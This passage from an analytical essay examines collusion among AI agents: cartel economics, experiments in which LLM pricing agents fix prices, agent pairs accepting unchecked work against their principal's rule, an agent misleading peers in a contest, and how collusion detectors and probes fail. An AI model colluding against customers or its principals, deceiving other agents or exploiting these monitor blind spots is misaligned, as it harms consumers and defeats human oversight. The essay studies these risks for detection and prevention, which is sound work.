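| Ivaldi and colleagues | Consumers | Prices that competition would produce | No |
| Hammond and colleagues | Anyone outside the arrangement | Usually a law, rule or ethical standard | Generally |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Whoever set the team's objective | That objective | No |

All three need a wronged party and a standard that the agents were meant to keep, so harm alone isn't enough. Suppose the seven purchasing agents agree to pay no more than $40 a pallet. The supplier earns less, but their firm told them to buy cheaply and owes the supplier no particular price. If the agents worked for seven competing firms, the same agreement could be a buyers' cartel, even if the messages were identical, because those firms are supposed to compete for supplies.

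Secrecy is better treated as a warning sign of collusion than as part of its definition. Sellers that fix a price on a public board cost their customers as much as sellers that fix it in private, and agents preparing a sealed bid for their firm have a good reason to keep it confidential. Nakamura and colleagues present one private message as unprompted collusion, but it is hard to tell from honest teamwork. In it, an agent tells a classmate that it will take a high-priority poster because the job suits its skills, and suggests that they avoid duplicating work.

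Their formal definition has the opposite weakness. It counts two or more agents as collusive if their choices lower the team's result by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. Two incompetent agents could meet that test without coordinating.

Intent would distinguish collusion from incompetence, but *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. Collusion here means cooperation that works against a principal or against a third party whose interests the agents were meant to respect. This definition doesn't require intent, but it does require evidence that the agents were acting together.

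### Agreement, tacit coordination and similarity

Suppose eight online shops buy the same battery for $10 and all sell it for $12. They may have agreed explicitly, in which case there are messages proposing the price. They may be coordinating tacitly, with each shop holding its price because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. Or they may merely be similar, because all eight run on the same model, which adds 20% to whatever an item costs.

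Customers pay $12 under each explanation, so the price alone can't show which is right. A better test is to have one shop cut its price to $11 and watch the others. Shops that only add 20% will stay at $12. Competing shops will probably match the cut and stay low for as long as it lasts. Shops that coordinate tacitly may drop well below $11 for a while, to make the cut unprofitable, and then return to $12 together.

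The boundaries are less clear for AI agents than for human managers. Hammond and colleagues expect the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion to break down when agents communicate in forms very different from ours. For example, a shop can use its public price as a message by moving it a cent each night to signal a rise. They also note that a common cause can correlate agents' decisions without direct communication, and two copies of one model share many such causes.

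### When a price cartel holds

Each member of a cartel can gain by cheating on it, so economists ask when the threat of punishment outweighs that gain. Suppose n sellers make the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the lowest price. If the sellers all charge the price that maximizes their total profit, Π per period, each earns Π/n. A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost Π in that period. From the next period on, the others sell at cost forever, and nobody makes a profit.

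Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a seller puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Staying in the cartel is worth

(Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth Π. The cartel therefore holds if Π / (n(1 − δ)) is at least Π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A cartel of three sellers needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to hold, and a cartel of eight needs at least 7/8. If total profit is $900 a week and the discount factor is 0.8, each of three sellers can expect $1,500 from staying in the cartel and $900 from cheating. With eight sellers, each can expect only $562.50 from staying and still $900 from cheating. A larger cartel is more fragile because each member has a smaller share to lose, while a cheat still gains the whole market.

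The threat is believable because a seller can't gain by charging more once the others are selling at cost. But the others have to notice the cheating first. If they take k periods to respond, the cheat keeps the whole market for that long, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a delay of two periods, eight sellers need a discount factor of about 0.94. A public price list shortens the delay, so it helps a cartel as well as its customers.

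Software that sets prices every hour easily meets this condition. Profit in the next hour is worth almost as much as profit in this one, so δ is close to 1 as long as the market is likely to continue, and even a hundred sellers need a δ of only 0.99. A large number of sellers is therefore weaker protection against collusion than it seems. However, the condition shows only that a cartel could last. Selling at cost is also stable, and the condition doesn't determine which of the two a group of agents will reach.

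### What pricing agents have done

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can reach the collusive outcome by themselves. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When a seller cut its price, it was punished for a limited time, and then prices gradually rose again, as one would expect from tacit coordination but not from mere similarity.

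Some evidence also comes from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. These figures suggest that the algorithms learned to collude, but they don't show how.

Q-learning needs long and costly training, and rivals can easily exploit it. Language models avoid both problems, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether they would collude too. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

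Fish and colleagues ran this 21 times with each of two instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both, but the first instruction led to clearly higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Total profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could write such an instruction without intending to fix prices.

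The agents' notes suggest a reason. Of more than 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that fear of retaliation can raise prices, but it was probably not the only reason, since so few sentences mentioned a price war. The agents also responded to a rival's low prices with low prices of their own for several periods. The main findings held when the two firms used different pricing agents, and when the agents used the newer GPT-5.2.

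Anthropic tested larger groups in August 2026, with three to eight agents each trying to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price of 10. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

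When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices when they compete hard. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far the prices stayed above 10 and what happened after a price cut, and Anthropic's description covers neither.

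Some models make explicit deals more readily than others. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, an experiment with 2025 models, reports strong signs of illegal conduct in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 19% with Grok 3 Beta. OpenAI's o3, one of the models tested, also judged the games, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

### Accepting work that nobody has checked

The sellers in these experiments served their own principals and harmed customers. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, September 2026) describes agents that broke their own principal's rule, and it is less clear that these agents colluded.

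In the set-up described in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both solve a task of their own, such as analysing code or searching data, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of what the other did. But according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, each message can hold only 200 characters, or about 1,000 in total per episode, and the logs average 5,289. The complete log never fits, so the rule requires both agents to reject all of each other's work.

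The reward favours breaking the rule. The pair earns 10 points for each correct verdict. If an agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it blindly earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In the runs by Luo and colleagues, the work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it earned an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule and rejecting it earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule was usually told that its verdict was wrong.

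Across ten models, both agents accepted unchecked work in 66% of all episodes and at least once in 94% of sequences. It became their settled practice in 79% of sequences. Being good at the task did not prevent this. On the ten sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success, and its pairs accepted unchecked work in 82% of episodes. The rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

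The models got there by different routes, which Rzeczpospolita describes:

| Route | Model that used it most | Closest form of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| The agents openly agree to accept each other's work | Gemini 3.7 Flash (90%) | Explicit agreement |
| One agent accepts and is rewarded, and the other follows | GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%) | Tacit coordination |
| Each agent separately decides to ignore the rule | Claude Opus 4.6 (68%) | Similarity |

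There is a good case for calling this adaptation to a broken rule, because the principal demanded evidence that could not be sent, then penalised the agents for acting on its absence. The agents were also not simply chasing points. When the researchers rewarded acceptance whether or not the work was correct, mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. The model seems to have broken the rule only when it could interpret the breach as serving accuracy. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, a follow-up with the same game, also calls the initial acceptance a reasonable adaptation, but objects to agents that keep accepting work after learning that the reward has ended.

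The argument that this was collusion starts from the instructions, which told the agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". The policy therefore came before the reward, and the agents could always have rejected the work. The principal also takes an acceptance to mean that somebody has read the log. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts approved work that was wrong, and the principal would have had no reason to look at it again.

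The audit definition doesn't settle whether the pairs colluded, because the answer depends on the principal's objective. Breaking the rule improved the result if the principal mainly wanted accurate verdicts, but defeated the purpose if it wanted checked work. The second reading seems right because the instructions ranked the rule above the reward, so pairs that openly negotiated a breach did collude. The Claude pairs are different, because two agents that break a rule side by side, for the same reasons, are both at fault but have hardly cooperated. Cahyono's results support this distinction. Many agents kept accepting unchecked work from a new partner that rejected theirs, which a bargain between two agents wouldn't explain.

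The purchasing firm could easily create the same problem. Suppose the laboratory and packaging agents must approve each other's payments after reading the full delivery file, which is too long for the message system. An honest agent would withhold approval and tell a manager that nobody can follow the rule. If the firm then marks that agent down for late payments, it teaches both agents to approve payments without reading the file.

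### A truce and a boycott

Agents can also agree to stop harming one another, as many of Anthropic's agents did after fighting over which language to rewrite a program in. They often apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. This is cooperation because it harms no principal except through delay, and it lets the people who gave the conflicting instructions resolve the conflict.

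Some Mythos 5 agents went further and settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers handed the code to the winner. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". It misled its peers, which is a separate wrong from collusion. The contest is a possible case of collusion because the losing agents gave up their users' instructions under a deal those users had never seen.

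The agents held the contest without knowing whether the organisation needed a fast program. It may have, and any settlement was arguably better than endless sabotage, but one user may have wanted another language because the staff could maintain it. If the laboratory and packaging agents both need the last of the month's budget, they can propose a split to their managers. But if they make the split without telling their managers, each has traded away something that belonged to its manager, even if the split is fair.

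A boycott raises the opposite problem, because the agents withhold work in the principal's name. In the Google DeepMind research swarm, some whistleblowers stopped work in protest at the fake proofs. This disadvantaged the organisers, who lost the agents' labour. But the organisers had asked for genuine proofs, and the agents refused to work in order to uphold that standard, and did so openly. A joint refusal on those terms is not collusion, even if it is inconvenient.

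A joint refusal to do corrupted work could become collusion if it went beyond that work. Suppose five purchasing agents find a false entry in the supplier file. Holding the payment that depends on it protects the firm. But if they refuse to pay any supplier until the manager removes the packaging agent they blame for the entry, they are using the firm's business to force a decision that belongs to the manager. They would be working together against their principal even if they were right about the packaging agent.

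### Whether shared values make collusion easier

Premise 1 requires agents that hold the same values and can confirm that they do. Such agents can predict and trust one another, as the members of a cartel need to. If sellers can read one another's plans and respond before a cheat makes its first sale, the delay k in the cartel condition is zero, so δᵏ is 1 and the condition holds for any number of sellers and any discount factor. Hammond and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments and inspect one another in ways that people can't. They present this mainly as a way to avoid conflict, but it would also help agents keep a corrupt promise.

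Similar agents may keep prices high even without future rounds in which to punish each other. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price, once. Both earn $6 if both choose high, and $2 if both choose low. If they differ, the one with the low price earns $9 and the other nothing. Each seller earns more with the low price whatever the other does, but both earn less if both choose low than if both choose high, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that a seller believes the other is a near copy that will make the same choice with probability q. It expects 6q from the high price and 2q + 9(1 − q) from the low one, so the high price looks better if q is above 9/13, or about 69%.

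Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Defenders say that an agent's choice is good evidence of what its copy will do. Critics reply that the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything, so the low price is still better. Anthropic's experiments give the argument little practical support so far. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, similarity led all its agents to settle on the same strategy and defect at the same moment, which ruined their own rewards. Cahyono found that mutual acceptance also developed between models from different companies, so it doesn't require a common origin.

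The main reply to the worry about trust is that the risk depends on which values the agents share. If every seller knows that the others would refuse to fix prices, none has a reason to suggest it. Luo and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a model they trained to base its verdicts on evidence it had received. They compared pairs of agents before and after the training. The two agents in each pair shared the same weights, so they were equally alike in both tests. Both agents accepted unchecked work in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% afterwards. This is strong evidence that similarity alone doesn't cause collusion, but it covers only one model in one game, and a habit of demanding evidence may do nothing to prevent price-fixing.

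General training in good behaviour seems less reliable. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a bluffing game and a game about managing a common resource. Supposedly safety-aligned agents used the tools when they gave an advantage, even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. Some agents may have treated this as part of the game, particularly in the bluffing game. Even so, a firm could not assume that a model that behaves well alone would refuse such tools.

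Sharing values also makes it more important that those values are good. A price cartel of eight sellers fails if one refuses to join and undercuts it. If each seller has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 57%. If all eight share one disposition, so that they all refuse or all join, the chance is only 10%. Shared values make the cartel more likely to fail only if they raise the chance of refusal above 57%.

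Loyalty to a principal is not enough, either. The pricing agents kept prices high because they were loyal to their firms. To refuse a deal that its own principal would profit from, an agent needs some commitment to the people outside the arrangement. The seven purchasing agents share a payment rule that protects the firm's money but doesn't cover how to treat suppliers. If all seven found that inventing the same rival offer got them lower prices, they could cheat every supplier on the list without breaking the rule.

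## Detecting collusion

A firm that cannot count on its agents to refuse corrupt deals needs a way to detect such deals. Inspecting the agents one at a time may not be enough, because collusion depends on how several agents' actions fit together, and each agent's record can look ordinary by itself.

Suppose each of the seven purchasing agents reviews ten payments from each of its six colleagues and holds about one in ten for a manager. The laboratory and packaging agents each hold six of the sixty payments they review, the usual number, but none of each other's. Only a comparison of pairs would show this pattern, and it would be weak evidence of collusion. An honest pair would pass all twenty of each other's payments about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the firm should expect two or three of 21 honest pairs to do so by chance. If each pair had exchanged a hundred payments instead of twenty,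 the chance that even one honest pair would pass them all would be about 1 in 1,800.

The firm doesn't know how many agents are colluding. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 120 for seven agents and 1,013 for ten. A detector that tested each group separately, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, would often flag innocent agents.

### Measuring what a coalition costs the team

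Colosseum, the auditing framework that Nakamura and colleagues first released in February 2026, looks for collusion in the results of the agents' choices. It uses tasks in which a formula scores all the choices together, so an auditor can calculate the best possible joint result. If F(x) is the team's score for the choices x, and x* is the best set of choices, the team's regret is

F(x*) − F(x).

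An agent's regret is the most it could have added to its share of the score by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose four purchasing agents each book a delivery slot for tomorrow. There are four morning slots worth 10 points each and four afternoon slots worth 6 each, so the best total is 40. The laboratory and packaging agents book two morning slots. To keep the loading bay clear for themselves, they falsely tell the fuel and office agents that the morning is full. The fuel and office agents book afternoon slots, so the total is 32 and the team's regret is 8. The fuel and office agents could each have gained 4 points by taking a free morning slot, while the other two could have gained nothing. The coalition advantage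 is the difference, 4 − 0 = 4.

Now suppose there are only two morning slots, so the best total is 32 no matter which agents get them. If the laboratory and packaging agents secretly agree to take both every day, the team's regret is zero. The coalition advantage is also zero, because no free slot would have served the other agents better. These measures can expose a coalition that wastes something, but they can't expose one that only takes more than its share.

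Team regret also missed some coalitions in a hospital scheduling task that Nakamura and colleagues designed. When a coalition included the agent that distributes supplies and had instructions to favour its own members, the team's regret stayed at the level of honest teams (0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the coalition usually gained an advantage. Regret rose clearly for these coalitions, to between 0.16 and 0.30, only when they had instructions to do damage even if they harmed themselves. Coalition advantage is more sensitive, but an auditor must already know who is in the coalition to calculate it. An auditor who tried every possible group and reported the largest advantage would face the false-alarm problem again.

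### Collusion in words and in actions

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a private channel is enough to start collusion. They gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel without suggesting any use for it, and compared the results with those of the same team without the channel. In a second version, the two agents also had instructions to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The experiment covered 19 models:

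| Change compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result without instructions, 11 out of 19, is close to the half expected by chance. Averaged over all the models, the channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Its average effect on coalition advantage was 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), so it may not have affected actions. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain when Nakamura and colleagues increased its paired runs from 10 to 50, but they had picked it because its gain already looked large. Their claim that most models show a propensity to collude is therefore too strong if it refers to the agents' actions.

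The evidence from messages is ambiguous too, since a private channel also gives agents more room for honest teamwork. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the judge model matched their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. But the raters often disagreed, especially about whether agents were trying to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The judge and the raters may read transcripts in much the same way and still both be unable to tell collusion from teamwork.

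Agents' messages were also a poor guide to their actions. Across the 19 models, changes in the collusion rating and changes in coalition advantage had a weak negative correlation that was not statistically significant, with or without instructions to favour the pair. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan a coalition in their messages and then make ordinary choices. Some Kimi-K2 agents gained little from colluding even when they chose first and had better options. In other cases, a pair gained an advantage although its messages looked innocent.

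If the purchasing firm read only the messages, it might suspend two agents whose plan failed, while checking only the results could cause it to miss a lie that other agents believed. In a meeting-scheduling task, the more agents repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability, the more the others believed it, but the team's total score changed much less.

### Probing every agent

Agents can coordinate in ways that a transcript does not reveal. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for collusion in the models' activations. This requires access to the activations of every agent's model, which a firm has if it runs open models itself. Otherwise, the firm depends on the model's provider to do the monitoring.

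Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 scenarios from 17 fields. In each one, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. For example, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver. In the collusion version, two members have secret instructions to favour the patient with the poorer prognosis because the hospital's largest benefactor wants this. These two confer privately before the public discussion. In the control version, all four members are honest. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed signs of coordination.

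A probe was trained to separate colluders from honest members using the activations at the end of each agent's public responses. If z is an agent's list of activations and d is the direction that best separates the two groups, the agent's score is s = z·d. A higher score means the agent's activations look more like a colluder's.

HELIOS, their statistical framework, turns these individual scores into a verdict on the group. It tests the hypothesis that nobody colludes against the hypothesis that some unknown group of at least two agents does. Let p₀(X) measure how likely the scores X are if nobody colludes, and let p_G(X) measure how likely they are if group G colludes. One natural statistic is the largest ratio over all possible groups:

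Λ = max p_G(X) / p₀(X).

The monitor raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold, which the firm sets according to how many false alarms it will accept.

If the firm knew which group to suspect and how that group's scores would behave, a test based on that group's ratio would catch at least as many cases as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. This guarantee doesn't hold when the group is unknown. The firm could then take the largest ratio, as above, or average the ratios over all groups, but nobody has shown that either is always better. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful against every possible coalition, and think there probably isn't one.

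### A few strong signals or many faint ones

A small example shows why the best test depends on the coalition. Suppose a firm runs ten agents. When nobody colludes, their scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The firm could look only at the highest score. All ten scores stay below a threshold c with probability Φ(c)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability to 95% gives a threshold of about 2.57. Or it could add up the scores and divide by √10, so that the result again has a standard deviation of 1. The 95% threshold for this scaled sum is 1.645.

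| Scores | Highest score (threshold 2.57) | Scaled sum (threshold 1.645) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents at 2.7 and 2.4, the other eight at 0 | 2.7, alarm | 1.61, no alarm |
| All ten agents at 0.8 | 0.8, no alarm | 2.53, alarm |

The highest score works better for a small coalition with strong signals, because the eight ordinary agents don't dilute it, while the sum works better when many agents each give a faint signal. If the firm uses both tests, it could keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less by allowing 2.5% for each, but this raises the thresholds to 2.80 and 1.96. Neither test would then flag the two agents in the first row.

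Rose and colleagues make the same argument about a single agent's scores over time. An agent that colludes rarely but obviously is easiest to catch by its highest score, while one that colludes constantly but subtly is easiest to catch by its total score.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses a statistic that doesn't require the firm to guess how many agents are colluding. For each possible group C, it calculates

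S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/m + 1/(n − m)),

where m is the number of agents in C, and then takes the largest value. For any given m, the most suspicious group always consists of the m highest scorers, so ten agents require only nine comparisons. But if all ten agents are at 0.8, S is zero for every group. A test that only compares agents with one another cannot detect a coalition of all of them, for the same reason that it cannot detect common drift.

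### How well the probes transfer

Rose and colleagues trained their detectors on the committee scenarios and then used them on other tasks without further training. Six of these tasks were kinds of teamwork, such as code review, stock recommendations and news writing. Another was a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly worked together. The researchers also tried the detectors on the work-checking game, in which agents accept unread work without being told to collude.

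They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a collusive run above an honest one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). These are the results for Qwen3 models:

| Group statistic | Six teamwork tasks | Blackjack | Collusion without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agent score | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Average of the top two scores minus average of the bottom two | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
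| Classifier using the spread and average of the scores | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Classifier using all four agents' activations, sorted by score | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Average similarity between the agents' activations | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

On blackjack, the best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 for each of the four models tested, but the best method varied by model. For GPT-OSS-20B, only the similarity measure did that well, and the other four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.77. A firm must choose its method before it knows which one will work, so the best result out of five overstates what it can expect. The test was also small, with 20 collusive runs and 20 honest ones.

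A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the teamwork tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the top and bottom scores had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, it caught 38% of collusive ones. That figure is rough because these tasks had only about three dozen honest runs. Collusion could also be harder to detect in larger groups. When two of eight Qwen3 agents colluded instead of two of four, the AUROC of the highest score fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on the teamwork tasks but stayed at 1.00 on blackjack.

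Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over time. The monitor starts with W = 1 and, after each round, multiplies W by the probability of that round's scores under collusion divided by their probability without it. If nobody colludes, the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the firm checks. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the alarm sounds when W reaches 20. If the ratio were 1.5 every week, the alarm would sound in the eighth week, when W reaches about 25.6.

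This method has not yet been tested on a large scale. It depends on knowing how honest agents normally score, and those scores can change when the firm rewrites its instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that its own alarm's false-alarm guarantee failed when the prompts were reworded.

The detectors transferred only partly to collusion without instructions. Three of the five did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Reading the agents' explanations would hardly have helped, since only 2 of the 229 episodes labelled collusive contained any reasoning about colluding. But Rose and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if even one agent accepted unchecked work, although their definition of collusion requires at least two agents. They also say some agents may have used poor judgement. The low scores could therefore reflect doubtful labels as well as weak detectors.

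### What the probes may be reading

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* identified three pitfalls in how researchers evaluate such monitors, which may explain the high scores. It reused NARCBench's committee scenarios in 2,500 simulated discussions among three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B.

Outcome leakage occurs when a monitor scores a run after the vote, because the votes themselves can reveal the collusion. In a successful collusion run, all the colluders vote for the option they were promoting, which honest agents rarely choose. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for that option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote, but detected no collusion before it. Language models that judged the transcripts reached 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

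This weakens NARCBench's near-perfect scores on the committee scenarios if its probes read the final votes. Rose and colleagues say in one passage that the activations come from three rounds of discussion, but in another that they come from the final recommendation. On the teamwork tasks, the probes read the final responses, and the agents' votes helped determine which runs counted as collusion, so leakage probably raised those scores too. Blackjack had no vote, so the problem matters less there.

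A more serious problem is that the probe may detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to collude. In NARCBench, every colluder had secret instructions and no honest agent did. To separate the two, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* added agents that received the same instructions with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of Xu and colleagues' detector, which compares an agent's activations with an average from harmless cases, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instructions.

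Training a probe with the refusers as examples of innocent agents appeared to fix this, because the probe then separated them from colluders perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text that the model processed, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe's training data had included no input like this, which may explain part of the fall. However, when the instructions were present, the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which the colluders had neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. It apparently responded more to what the agents had read than to what they did.

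Rose and colleagues had taken two precautions against such shortcuts. They gave all four agents an identical request for their final recommendation, and they confirmed that a probe trained to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents found no difference between the halves. Neither precaution deals with this problem, because the colluders' system prompts still contained their secret instructions, which also affect the activations.

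The doubt extends to most of NARCBench's results, including blackjack, because the colluders had instructions there too. If it is justified, that would also help explain why the probes did poorly in the work-checking game, where no agent had been told to collude. The doubt matters less for Xu and colleagues' results, because they were looking for agents that an outsider had corrupted, and a firm would want to know that an agent had received a malicious instruction. But if the firm suspended every flagged agent, it would also punish those that had refused the instruction.

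The third pitfall affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read the conversation. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so monitors had no such argument to detect. The researchers' best monitor of public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for their strongest probe. They call this limit on monitors the public-record ceiling.

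In one comparison, Rose and colleagues tested the probes against Claude Sonnet, which read the blackjack transcripts with some examples to guide it and caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs. The comparison is less impressive because the probes had indirect access to the colluders' secret instructions through the activations, while Claude had only the conversation. The purchasing firm can read its agents' prompts and could find such an instruction without a probe. A probe would be more useful for detecting collusion that no prompt mentions.

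There is some evidence that this is possible. In another experiment in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, agents chose whether to accept an invitation to collude, and 1,802 accepted while 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers had removed the instructions. With the instructions left in, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 2% of discussions involved collusion, about half of its flags would be wrong.

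The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt. Their probes distinguished these agents from agents with honest training almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), even in messages written before any of them had publicly argued for the target. This is the most encouraging result for internal detection, but the agents had learned the goal from replies that colluders wrote in earlier runs, so the probes may have detected traces of those replies instead of the goal itself.

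## Preventing collusion and ending it once formed

A firm that finds its agents colluding can forbid or penalise collusion, retrain the agents, erase their memory or replace some of them. Researchers have tried all of these on language models. A written ban alone had very little effect, and replacing one of two colluding agents often failed because the other kept colluding.

### A written ban and an enforced one

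The simplest measure is to add a line to the agents' instructions forbidding collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with enforced penalties in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could see past quantities, prices and profits but could not exchange messages. They could still collude by dividing the market, so that each made mostly one good and left the other to its rival.

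One group of firms had no rule against collusion. A second group had prompts that prohibited collusion and market division. For a third group, a program checked the public record for warning signs, such as both firms changing their output together or each concentrating on one good. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms that stopped could work off their penalties. There were 90 runs of each version. The collusion score compares the outcome with what competing firms would do.

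| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban's effect also varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini, although each average covers only 15 runs.

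The enforced version relies on a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit from colluding, p the chance that the monitor detects it and acts, and S the loss that follows. Collusion doesn't pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If colluding earns a firm an extra $300 and the monitor acts 60% of the time, a penalty must cost the firm at least $500 on average to cancel the gain. An agent that cares only about profit should then comply. In practice, the penalties did not deter all collusion, since the program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run.

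It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The monitor and the collusion score were both based on concentration and specialisation, so a firm could lower its fines and its score by making a little more of the second good while prices stayed high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may explain part of that. The agents also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, and these reminders may have caused some of the effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

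### What carries over from human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools of competition authorities into sanctions, leniency for those who report, monitoring and audit, market design, and governance, and suggests an AI version of each. The paper collects ideas and earlier results, but doesn't test the whole set of mechanisms.

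Proposed sanctions for collusion include lowering an agent's reward, taking away its tools or access to shared memory, and excluding it from valuable transactions. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, Q-learning sellers paid a penalty for pricing above the market average, and collusion approached zero as the penalty grew.

Leniency gives cartel members a reason to report one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

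Suppose the laboratory and packaging agents secretly approve each other's doubtful payments. Each gains 20 points, but an audit has a 20% chance of exposing them, in which case each loses 50 points. If both stay silent, each gets 10 points on average. The firm then offers 15 points to the first agent to report, which gives up its gain but avoids the penalty. If its partner stays silent, an agent gets 15 points by reporting and an average of 10 by staying silent. If its partner reports, an agent that stays silent ends up with −30 points, while one that also reports has an even chance of 15 or −30. Reporting is therefore better whatever the partner does.

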